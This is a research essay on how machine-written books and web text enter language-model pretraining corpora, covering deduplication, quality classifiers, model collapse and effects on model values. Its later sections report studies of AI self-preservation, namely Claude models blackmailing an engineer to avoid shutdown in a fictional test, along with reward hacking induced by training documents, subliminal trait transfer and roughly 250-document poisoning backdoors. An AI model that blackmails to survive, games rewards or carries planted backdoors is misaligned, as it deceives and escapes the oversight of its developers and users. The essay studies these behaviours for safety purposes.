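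Olmo 3 divides these numbers into 26 bands of 11 and compares two documents further only if all 11 numbers match in at least one band. Two documents with similarity s meet this condition with probability 1 − (1 − s¹¹)²⁶. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a German academic web corpus, gives the equivalent formula for a looser setting with 14 bands of eight.

| Similarity | Chance of a match, 26 bands of 11 | Chance of a match, 14 bands of 8 |
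|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 7 million |
| 0.5 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 41% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 92% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The Olmo 3 team then calculates the exact similarity of the matching documents to remove false matches. This step is useful because only 19% to 67% of the matches in the German corpus had a true similarity of at least 0.8, depending on which collections the researchers compared.

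None of this catches paraphrased text. "The ferry to the island leaves at nine each morning" and "Every morning at nine, a ferry departs for the island" give the same information but share no five-word run, so their similarity is zero. Because a chatbot words its answer differently each time, a hundred guides to the Azores could repeat the same advice, and the same mistakes, without any two counting as near-copies.

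Light rewriting can also be enough to get a copied book past deduplication. If someone changes one word in every 20, about 77% of the book's five-word runs stay the same (0.95⁵), and the similarity between the two versions falls to about 0.63. Olmo 3's settings would match them only about 15% of the time, and the exact check would probably reject the match.

When Olmo 3's pipeline finds near-copies, it keeps the most recently crawled one. This makes sense when a page's owner corrects it over time, but if the owner had a chatbot polish a few paragraphs in 2024, the pipeline would keep the polished version and discard the human-written original. A developer who wants to avoid machine text should keep the oldest copy instead.

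A final pass removes repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words, while keeping at least one copy of each. If the guide's publisher had pasted the same safety disclaimer into a hundred guides, this pass would remove most copies of the disclaimer but leave the rest of the text.

### Scoring and mixing

The pipeline sorts the remaining pages into 24 topics and gives each page a quality score. The scoring model uses fastText, a fast method that averages learned numbers for the words on a page and converts the result into a probability that the page is good. It can't assess whether a plot makes sense or a fact is correct. The Olmo 3 team trained it with good examples from four sources and ordinary web pages as bad examples. Three of the four sources consist of conversations with chatbots or instructions with model-written answers. The fourth is Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a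 Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

The pipeline ranks each page against others on the same topic, and the rank determines how often the page appears in training. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% of pages are left out and the top 5% appear seven times. The Azores guide would be ranked against other travel pages, many of which are probably thin hotel adverts, so a clear and well-organised guide might rank highly. The novel would be ranked against other literature pages. A machine-written book could therefore get seven times the normal weight, when a cautious developer would want to give it less.

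Some other pipelines discard text with high perplexity, a test that chatbots' predictable prose would easily pass.

The last step sets each topic's share of the mix. The team trained many tiny models on different mixes, tested them, and used the results to predict which mix would work best. The predicted best mix gave much more weight to science and software and less to most other topics. This would probably reduce the novel's weight, but it would reduce the weight of human-written novels just as much.

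### Whether quality classifiers favour machine prose

Olmo 3's classifier follows the design of one from DataComp-LM (DCLM), a 2024 project that compared ways of filtering web text. DCLM's examples of good text came from ELI5 and from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of model-generated instructions and answers. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that these examples are mostly questions and answers rather than the kind of prose found in books. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined pages that a classifier of this type had misjudged, and suggests that the classifier may have learned to give lower scores to news articles and other text without a question-and-answer format.

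These two tendencies may have opposite effects on books. A guidebook that explains things in a chatbot's helpful tone resembles the good examples in both style and format, while a novel has the wrong format whether a person or a machine wrote it.

The classifier in *GneissWeb* (2025) is the most likely to favour machine-written books. Of its 200,000 examples of good text, 190,000 came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles written by the language model Mixtral. The bad examples were web pages that a larger Mixtral model had rated poorly. The classifier therefore learned to treat machine-written stories and textbooks as good text.

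A classifier trained on a language model's ratings can also inherit the model's biases, even if none of the training text is machine-written. For FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, a Llama model rated web pages for educational value, and a smaller classifier learned to predict the ratings. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) tested the classifier on pages before and after rewriting them in the style of Wikipedia. The rewritten versions scored higher in all 26 subject areas. Human raters then applied the same criteria to 100 documents, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the Llama model's. The researchers chose documents whose scores had changed the most, so the typical gap is probably smaller. Chatbots can easily produce a neutral, encyclopaedic tone, which could raise the score of a guidebook to the Azores even if its author knew little about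 the islands.

*One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) tested this more directly by running standard quality classifiers on online comments by people and by language models. The models' comments clustered in the middle tier for document quality, while the human ones were more spread out. A filter that drops only the worst text would therefore keep a larger share of the machine comments, but one that keeps only the very best might keep a larger share of the human ones. Short comments are a poor guide to how a classifier would treat a book chapter.

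A developer can cheaply test whether a particular classifier keeps machine-written and human-written text at different rates. The developer would take passages from books published before December 2022, have several chatbots write passages on the same subjects, and compare the share of each group that the classifier keeps. If it kept 60% of machine-written books but only 30% of human-written ones, filtering would raise the machine-written share of a collection from 15% to 26%.

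### What search engines and model judges prefer

Researchers have studied this kind of preference more thoroughly in retrievers, the models that search engines use to find passages relevant to a query. Several studies found that retrievers ranked machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues that this happens because retrievers overrate documents with low perplexity, meaning more predictable text.

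*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) instead found that the preference depends on the retriever's training data. After training on human-written passages, a retriever called Contriever strongly favoured human text, scoring +96.4 on a scale where positive numbers mean a preference for human writing. After training on a machine-written version of the same passages, it scored −49.7. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) offers a compatible explanation, that retrievers learn to use superficial features of the relevant passages in their training data as a shortcut.

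If quality classifiers work the same way, developers could correct the preference by replacing the chatbot answers in the classifiers' training examples with well-edited human prose from before 2022, including fiction. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of English and French models, gives some support for this. It reports that classifiers ranked test questions hidden in a large web corpus very differently, depending on how each classifier had been trained.

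The evidence on larger models that judge text is less consistent. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that two Llama models clearly preferred model-written summaries to human ones, and that further training reduced this preference, most when the training text was human-written. But in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a model judge gave about the same scores to human documents and to model rewrites of them. The results may differ because rewriting keeps the content of the original, whereas a model writing its own summary also chooses what to include.

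Using a judge from a different company probably wouldn't help. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed earlier experiments on this bias and found that the models shared a preference for machine-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own writing.

A better approach is to ask the judge whether a machine wrote the text, as well as how good it is. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that the newest general-purpose models recognise machine-written text about as well as Pangram's latest detector. One of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, cost $27 per 1,000 documents averaging about 750 words. At that price, labelling half a million documents would cost about $13,500, and a developer could use the labels to train a small classifier that is cheap enough to run on the whole corpus. The classifier would make more mistakes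 than the model that produced the labels, so it would be better to use it to downweight documents than to remove them.

### How much AI text web corpora contain

In 2024, the FineWeb team made an early attempt to track machine-written text by counting words and phrases that ChatGPT overused, such as "delve", in successive crawls. Their frequency rose steeply after ChatGPT's release, but models trained on the newer crawls did not seem to perform worse. The method could show a trend in machine-written text but not how much there was. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that such words still stand out in very large collections of text.

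Newer estimates use detectors. Pew ran the free Pangram detector on about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) reports that around 10% of the July 2026 sample showed strong signs of AI authorship. That sample includes many old pages, and among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Pew put the share at 35%.

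Visokay and colleagues estimated a much higher total, about 24% for August 2026, using the same free detector and a second one. They counted AI-edited pages as well as generated ones and corrected for text that the detectors miss, while Pew reported only what its detector flagged. They also included pages in other languages, but those had less AI text than English pages, so language doesn't explain the gap.

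The share of pages with AI text is also growing faster. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. At those rates, the share would have been about 11% when Olmo 3's crawls ended. A developer who used the same pipeline on the latest crawl would start with more than twice that share.

Excerpts from self-published books are likely to come from the part of the web with the most AI text. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. They found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages in the bottom group, which is made up of personal sites, small businesses and local organisations. Most authors' websites are presumably in the bottom group.

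All these figures describe the web before filtering. The share of AI text in a finished corpus could be lower, because spam rules remove some of the sites that publish it in bulk, or higher, because fluent machine text passes the other rules more often than the average page does. Testing a random sample of the finished corpus would show which, and 10,000 documents would cost about $270 at the price Desai and colleagues report.

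### Model collapse

If this much machine text gets through the filters, it could make later models worse. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. In the best-known demonstration, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when each generation was also trained on 10% of the original human text.

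Collapse removes rare things first. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a progressive loss of the ability to represent unlikely events. Suppose one sentence in a million mentions a particular village festival. If a model reproduces that rate perfectly and generates a million sentences, there is still a 37% chance that none mentions the festival. In that case, a new model trained only on those sentences could not learn about it, and neither could any of its successors.

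*A Tale of Tails* (2024) developed a theory of how losing rare material from training data changes scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data. After that loss, adding machine-written text may stop helping because it repeats what the model has already learned. Experiments on arithmetic and on text generated by Llama 2 supported the theory.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that these experiments relied on an unrealistic assumption. Each generation of text replaced most or all of what came before, whereas in reality new text piles up beside the old. They analysed linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship to data, because the mathematics is simple enough to solve exactly. If each generation replaces the data, the error that comes from noise grows in proportion to the number of generations.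 If the data accumulate, that error never exceeds the first generation's multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly. They got steadily worse when new text replaced the old, but not when it accumulated.

Books fit the second case better, because old novels remain available when chatbots write new ones. But developers can partly recreate the first case if they favor recent books or keep only the newest copy of each page, since both practices replace old text with new. A fixed token budget does the same, because every machine-written book added takes space from other text.

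Even by the higher estimate, a year's machine-written books would make up only about 1.6% of a training mix the size of Olmo 3's. Overall benchmark scores might hardly change, and any loss of ability would probably show up first in areas where these books are a large share of the text, such as recent travel writing or contemporary romance.

### Text that developers generate on purpose

Developers also train on machine-written text deliberately. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that the builders of one corpus, Nemotron-CC, had a model rephrase two trillion tokens, and that several recent language models trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes rewriting low-quality pages that filters would normally discard. This makes it hard to argue that machine-written text is harmful in itself.

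How much machine-written text helps in training depends on the kind of text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 1,000 language models trained on web text, machine-written text and mixtures of the two. Models trained only on rephrased web pages learned no faster than those trained on the originals. With plenty of data, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds original text reached the same word-prediction accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained only on the originals. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%.

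Textbook-style material that a model generated from scratch did worse. Models trained on it alone were notably worse at predicting many other kinds of text, and mixtures that included it showed some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict. This is the more worrying result for books, because a chatbot's guide to the Azores is closer to a generated textbook than to a rephrased web page. Rephrasing preserves facts and rare details that a person wrote down, while a chatbot working from a short prompt has to supply them itself. The experiments covered only one round of training on machine text, so they can't show what happens over several rounds.

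The 30% figure applies to text that researchers produced from known sources with known prompts, so it should not reassure anyone about unlabelled text. If a corpus already contains machine-written pages and books, adding rephrased text will give the developer more machine text than intended. For example, a training mix that is 30% rephrased text and 70% web text will be 44% machine-written if a fifth of the web text is machine-written.

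Some developers, such as the Olmo 3 team, carefully check the synthetic text they choose. After the main stage of training, the team trained its models on another 100 billion tokens, about 58% of them from datasets it labelled synthetic. To test a candidate dataset, the team typically took a partly trained model, trained it further on 5 billion tokens from the dataset and 5 billion from the web, and compared it with a model trained further on 10 billion tokens from the web alone. The team tried five kinds of synthetic text from Nemotron-CC and kept only one, a set of questions and answers. The other four did worse than natural text. If text made specifically for training fails that often, there is little reason to assume that books generated for quick sale will help.

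A developer could put machine-written books through the same test. Five billion tokens is about 50,000 novels. The comparison should be with human-written novels of the same genres and years, because a comparison with web pages would also measure the effect of adding fiction. The usual benchmarks cover mathematics, programming and general knowledge, so a model could do well on them even if its stories became more alike or its travel advice less accurate. The developer would also need to measure how varied the model's writing is and check its answers on the subjects the books cover.

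## How machine-written text can change a later model's values

Training on machine-written books could change a model's behavior even if its scores on every test of ability stay the same. The model might expect AI systems to deceive people because its training text often described them doing so. It might pick up a preference from the model that wrote the text, or treat a chatbot's tidy plots as the normal way to tell a story. Researchers have tested the first two effects by training models on text generated by other models. The evidence for the third comes mostly from studies of what models write. None of these experiments used machine-written books from a store, so any estimate of the risk from such books relies on evidence from other kinds of text.

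### Text about AI

Language models learn how an AI assistant behaves partly from what people have written about AI, including science fiction and research on AI safety. Some researchers worry that this could be self-fulfilling, because a model trained on many stories about treacherous machines might act treacherously when told that it is an AI. Researchers call behaviour misaligned when it goes against what the developer intended.

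*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets). Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of longer or better text. One model got this text unchanged, and another got it with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got the unchanged text plus documents in which an AI faced a serious choice and acted badly (for one model) or well (for the other). Language models wrote these documents, which included news articles, research papers and science fiction and made up about 1% of the training text.

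The team then gave each model 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The team generated no documents for the other 1,503, to test whether the effect would spread to them.

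| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. The bad examples made no difference on the questions without matching documents. The models were small and only chose between two answers, so the results don't show what a large model would do when it can act for itself. The team also trained only one model of each kind, because training is expensive.

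Documents that only describe a bad behaviour can make a model trained on them more likely to show it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Anthropic, 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developer did not intend, such as by tampering with the test. A Claude model wrote one set of documents about how Claude often does this and another about how it never does. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking. The team trained several models further on each set. In one of them, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. The team describes these results as preliminary.

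In both experiments, the effect depended on what the documents described. A thriller about a murderous robot would presumably affect a model in much the same way whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Most machine-written books, such as travel guides and romances, don't describe how AI systems behave, so the problem mainly concerns science fiction and popular books about AI.

### A test with machine-written novels

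One experiment used machine-written novels, though they were not made to sell. Silverbook's funding proposal, *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, asked for about $5,000 to produce many thousands of books intended to improve future training data slightly. Silverbook, posting as Aaron, later released 5,000 novels that retell existing plots in *Silicon Morality Plays*. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a helpful AI companion who doesn't turn evil. Silverbook borrowed plots because models writing without them did not end their stories at a suitable point, and the stories drifted towards a "homogenized and flavorless sloploaf".

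Tice and colleagues tested a collection that matches this description. Its 5,219 stories totalled about 881 million tokens, so the average story was longer than a typical novel. They added the collection to the midtraining data of a model whose other text contained little about AI, and it made up just under 2% of the total. They describe the results as negative, because the stories reduced misaligned choices far less than the documents about specific high-stakes decisions did.

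They suggest that novels are an inefficient way to teach this, since most of the text is about scenery, plot and other characters. A small model may also fail to connect a kind robot on a raft with a decision about whether to deceive its developers. Another possible reason is that the more successful documents closely resembled the test questions.

A second collection, of shorter stories about benevolent beings that always help humanity, did slightly better. *Special Persona Training* describes the collection and reports that it has 40,000 generated stories of about 10,000 words each. Tice and colleagues trained a model on 28,872 stories of this kind. When they told the model that it was one of these beings, it made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on unchanged text. But the stories seemed to work less well than dense, repetitive text stating that the beings are always good.

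These results are mildly reassuring about ordinary machine-written novels. If hundreds of millions of tokens of fiction written to improve a model's behaviour had little effect, a similar amount of fiction that only occasionally features robots would probably have even less. But the questions were all about how an AI should behave, so they could not have shown whether the model's stories became more alike or whether its views on other subjects changed.

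### Traits carried by unrelated text

A model can pick up a trait from text that has no visible connection to that trait, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and that is called subliminal learning. Removing text about AI would not prevent it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which starts with two copies of the same model. Researchers tell one copy, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then train the other copy, the student, on the remaining lists and ask for its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before the training.

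The usual explanation depends on the teacher and student models starting with the same parameters. Giving the teacher a preference for cats changes how it calculates every answer, including which numbers it tends to list. Training the student to produce similar lists shifts its parameters in a similar direction, which also makes it more likely to name cats. A student with different starting parameters would need a different shift to learn the same lists, and there is no obvious reason for that shift to make it more likely to name cats.

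Several experiments support this explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes training a Qwen model on number lists from an OLMo model that favoured cats, dogs or tigers, and then swapping the roles. The preferences did not transfer in either direction. After training on lists from the OLMo model that favoured tigers, Qwen named tigers 2.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% without that training.

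Ordinary prose can carry a trait too, which matters more for books. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher was a Qwen model that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy. It answered 11,000 general instructions, and training on those answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of another copy of the model by 16.8 percentage points. A copy trained on an ordinary teacher's answers did not improve. Nemotron, a model from a different family, did not improve either. It scored 9.5% after training on the skilled teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on an ordinary teacher's.

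More recent work has found a weaker effect between different models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models on lists of numbers from teacher models that favoured a particular animal. They counted the students that became more likely to name that animal than any of the comparison students, whose teachers had no added preference.

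| Teacher and student | Students that beat every comparison student | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting parameters but differently ordered training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo models | 14% | 2.5 points |

All these shares are well above chance, so the effect doesn't require the teacher and student to share a starting point. But without a shared starting point the effect was usually tiny, and the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's language ability. Preferences may pass between models more easily through prose than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text, since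 text that never mentions something can still contain hints of it.

Researchers disagree about whether the effect would occur in pretraining. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters, as pretraining does. It also usually weakened when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those used in training. Tang and colleagues did get a transfer while training all the parameters, but their model had only 160 million.

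It is also unclear how much these experiments reveal about values. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that a student of an owl-loving teacher may have acquired the teacher's liking for owls, or just the idea of owls. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop a preference similar to the teacher's but not the same. A developer who tested only for the teacher's known trait could therefore miss a related one.

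The main protection for books is that a new model normally starts pretraining with random parameters, so it doesn't share a starting point with the chatbots that wrote some of its training data. Tang and colleagues also found that student models taken from early in pretraining picked up little. The risk is greater when a developer continues training an existing model on recent books, because a chatbot built from that same model may have written some of them. OpenAI is probably the most exposed, since most authors who use AI use ChatGPT. A company with a less popular chatbot would have less of its own model's writing in the same books.

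### Sameness in machine-written fiction

A chatbot's novels could also affect a later model by resembling one another. *StoryScope* (2026) describes 61,608 human- and machine-written stories by narrative features, such as how the plot unfolds, rather than word choice. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) counts 304 of these features, in ten groups, and cautions that those labelled "perspective" don't fully measure what literary scholars mean by a story's voice.

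The narrative features alone separated human from machine stories with a score of 93.2%, on a measure that balances missed stories against false alarms. The machine-written stories had more explicit themes and neater links between cause and effect, were more likely to present events in order, and varied less in structure than the human-written ones. Editing a chatbot's sentences but keeping its plot would leave most of these features in place.

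Much of this sameness seems to come from post-training. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models before and after post-training. Afterwards, the models' stories moved between themes more uniformly, replaced strong emotions with neutral ones, and varied less in style. The gap between machine and human writing was largest for professional literary fiction.

Machine-written novels could pass this sameness on to new models. A base model, which has not yet had any post-training, learns what fiction is like from its pretraining corpus. If chatbots wrote many of the novels in that corpus, the base model will start with a narrower idea of fiction, and post-training may narrow it further.

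Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of human novels tell events out of order, and that post-training always halves the share a model has learned. The first chatbot, trained only on human novels, then writes 20% of its novels that way. If the next corpus is half human novels and half chatbot novels, 30% of them will be out of order, and the next chatbot will write 15% that way. If every later corpus has the same mix, with the chatbot half coming from the latest chatbot, the share in the corpus levels off at about 27%. Without human novels, it would keep halving towards zero.

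The same could happen to the moral content of stories, including which characters the plot rewards, how conflicts end and whether anyone stays angry. No single novel would look harmful, and one in which everyone talks through their problems may be good. But a model trained mostly on such stories might offer the same kind of resolution to every user who asks for a plot or for advice. *StoryScope* and *Narrative Flattening* measured what current models write, so they don't show how strongly a later model would inherit these habits. A related problem is model collapse, in which unusual stories are the easiest to lose.

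### How much text it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of how many documents an attack needs, found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to give a model a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when it encounters a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with pretraining datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, even though the documents made up a far smaller share of the larger datasets.

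This doesn't mean that 250 machine-written novels could change a model's values. An attacker can choose a trigger that appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, so adding more ordinary text doesn't teach the model a different response to it. But every story in the corpus can influence a general tendency, such as preferring tidy endings, so a million human novels with messier endings would counteract a thousand chatbot novels with tidy ones. For such tendencies, the machine-written share of the text should matter more than the number of machine-written documents. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Phantom Transfer* when they trained models to favour a particular subject.

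People who generate books for quick sale have no reason to include a backdoor trigger. An attacker might include one, but could just as easily write the documents by hand, so filtering out machine-written text does little to prevent backdoors.

The experiments on AI behaviour used much more text than the backdoor study. Hu and colleagues saw most of the change in reward hacking within about 59 million tokens, or roughly 590 novels. Tice and colleagues spread about 5.5 billion tokens of documents through all of pretraining and midtraining, but got larger changes by adding only 500 million tokens near the end.

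Machine-written books are unlikely to match these doses by accident. Suppose a developer trained on a full year's output, about 96 billion tokens by the higher estimate, and 1% of the text described how AI systems behave. That 1% would be about 1 billion tokens, or 0.016% of a training mix the size of Olmo 3's. The documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment, all about AI, made up a share about 60 times as large.

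Sameness in fiction is a different matter, because chatbots may have written much of the recent fiction in a corpus. Developers should also be more careful with text used late in training. The final stages are short, and developers often reserve their best text for them, so a few thousand well-written chatbot novels could make up a much larger share of that text than of the main corpus.

### What survives post-training

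Post-training reduces many of these effects but doesn't reliably remove them. Tice and colleagues post-trained all their models the same way, first on about 2 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model made the misaligned choice on the questions with matching documents.

| Documents added | Before post-training | After post-training |
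|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% |
| Badly behaved AI, throughout training | 51% | 27% |
| Badly behaved AI, midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Badly behaved AI, in a short extra stage at the end | 74% | 46% |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout training | 9% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AI, midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Well-behaved AI, in a short extra stage at the end | 1% | 15% |

The good examples still helped in every case, although post-training weakened their effect. The effect of the bad examples is harder to interpret, because a model given them late ended up worse than one that never had them, but a model trained on them throughout ended up better. One possible explanation is that learning to recognise bad behaviour early makes a model easier to train out of it.

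Hu and colleagues found that realistic post-training removed the most serious effects of their documents, including attempts to tamper with tests. Smaller effects sometimes remained, such as a greater tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear about politics. The team applied each post-training method separately and expects the usual combination to remove more.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a test on a larger model. The team trained a model similar in size to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, using either the good examples or the bad ones. They then put it through post-training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, but left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the good examples still gave better results than the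 bad ones, though the gap was smaller. There was no consistent difference in more realistic conversations, and all the versions had about the same average scores when acting as agents. On some tests, the bad examples gave better results.

A small amount of contrary training can also override what a model learned from a large amount of earlier text. For *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI decides which ship to send on a trading run. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens describing dispatchers who follow a charter instead of seeking the most profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the team replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured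 profit, this fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

Text from earlier in training seems to matter more in situations that post-training doesn't cover. In another of Baines and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuning examples illustrated only five of the charter's seven rules. The model followed the other two rules 53% of the time if it had trained on the documents about the charter, and 19% if it had not. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values because of documents they trained on earlier.

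A developer can therefore expect post-training to correct most habits that the developer tests for and has training examples for. Few developers are likely to have examples that teach a model to vary its plots. Current post-training already makes fiction flatter, so it is more likely to make machine-written novels more alike than to make them more varied.

### Machine-written text that improves behaviour

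The strongest argument against filtering out all machine-written text is that some of it makes models behave better. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, language models wrote all the documents that reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. A perfect filter for machine-written text would have removed those documents while keeping every human-written story about a computer that kills people.

Anthropic has found similar benefits in larger models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They suspected that when safety training did not cover a situation, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction. They had a model write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of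 how Claude should behave. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories, about as much text as 140 novels, significantly reduced misaligned behaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail.

A larger collection, which combined such stories with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers. This result is more encouraging than OpenAI's, but the two are hard to compare. Anthropic's documents described Claude's character in detail, and its later training also aimed at good behaviour, while OpenAI used general documents about AI and deliberately left out safety training.

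Kutasov and colleagues' stories worked much better than the retold classics in Tice and colleagues' test, and used far fewer tokens. Many of the stories explained why the AI acted as it did, which probably helped the models apply the lesson elsewhere. Kutasov's team doesn't know which features mattered, and says any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

Machine-written books on sale may have some of the same advantages. Companies train chatbots to be polite and to refuse to write certain kinds of abuse, so an average chatbot novel may contain less cruelty or bigotry than an average self-published novel by a person. But nobody wrote these books to teach a model good behaviour, and most have no AI characters for it to learn from. The experiments therefore support generating suitable text on purpose and keeping a record of it.

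### Filtering by content instead of authorship

A developer worried about how books portray AI should filter by content, because human-written books can contain the same portrayals. Tice and colleagues filtered with a list of terms for AI in general and for intelligent non-human characters portrayed negatively, such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and removing that text reduced the model's misaligned choices from 45% to 31%.

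Such a broad filter removes useful discussion of AI as well as stories about killer robots, and a model with little information about AI may not know how an AI should behave. On a personality test, the filtered model gave more manipulative or callous answers than the unfiltered one, probably because its answers were closer to random guesses. Filtering also helped much less than adding examples of AI making good decisions. Before post-training, the model with both filtering and good examples made misaligned choices 4% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples alone. After post-training, neither was consistently better. A developer could therefore keep most human-written science fiction and add the good examples.

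Content filters can't deal with subliminal learning, because the text that carries the trait looks harmless. Authorship therefore matters, and ideally the developer would know both whether a model wrote each book and which model it was. Identifying the model is harder, and the features in *StoryScope* scored only 68.4% at identifying which of six sources a story came from. A developer with its own popular chatbot could instead train a detector on that chatbot's writing and use it to keep the chatbot's books out of any further training of the same base model.

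A content filter also can't do much about sameness, because a tidy, good-natured romance is a problem only when there are too many like it. The developer therefore needs to limit the share of machine-written novels in each genre, which doesn't require a perfect detector or the removal of every chatbot novel. In the invented example, lowering the chatbots' share of the novels from a half to a tenth would mean that about 38% of all the novels told events out of order, close to the original 40%.

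## Combining the signals to drop, downweight or tag a book

A developer who wants to limit the share of machine-written books in a corpus can use several imperfect signals, including publication date, genre, the author's record, sales, labels and a detector's score. The developer can combine them with Bayes' rule into one probability that a book is machine-written, and then drop the book, hold it for review, sample it less often, or keep it with a tag in the training text.

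### From signals to a probability

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. If 15% of similar books are machine-written, the odds for any one of them are 15 to 85, or about 0.18. Each signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

final odds = prior odds × ratio for signal 1 × ratio for signal 2 × …

probability = final odds ÷ (1 + final odds)

The prior odds that a book is machine-written come from its date and genre. Suppose a detector misses 20% of machine-written books and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. A flag then multiplies the odds by 80 (0.80 ÷ 0.01), and a pass multiplies them by about 0.2 (0.20 ÷ 0.99). The table applies these ratios to three collections. The 0.01% starting share is an assumption, and the other two are rounded from the studies of new books.

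| Collection | Chance before testing | After a flag | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books from before 2023 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.002% |
| Recent self-published genre fiction | 15% | 93% | 3% |
| Ebooks from 2025, all subjects | 50% | 99% | 17% |

A flag on an old book is almost certainly a mistake, while the same flag on a 2025 ebook is almost certainly right.

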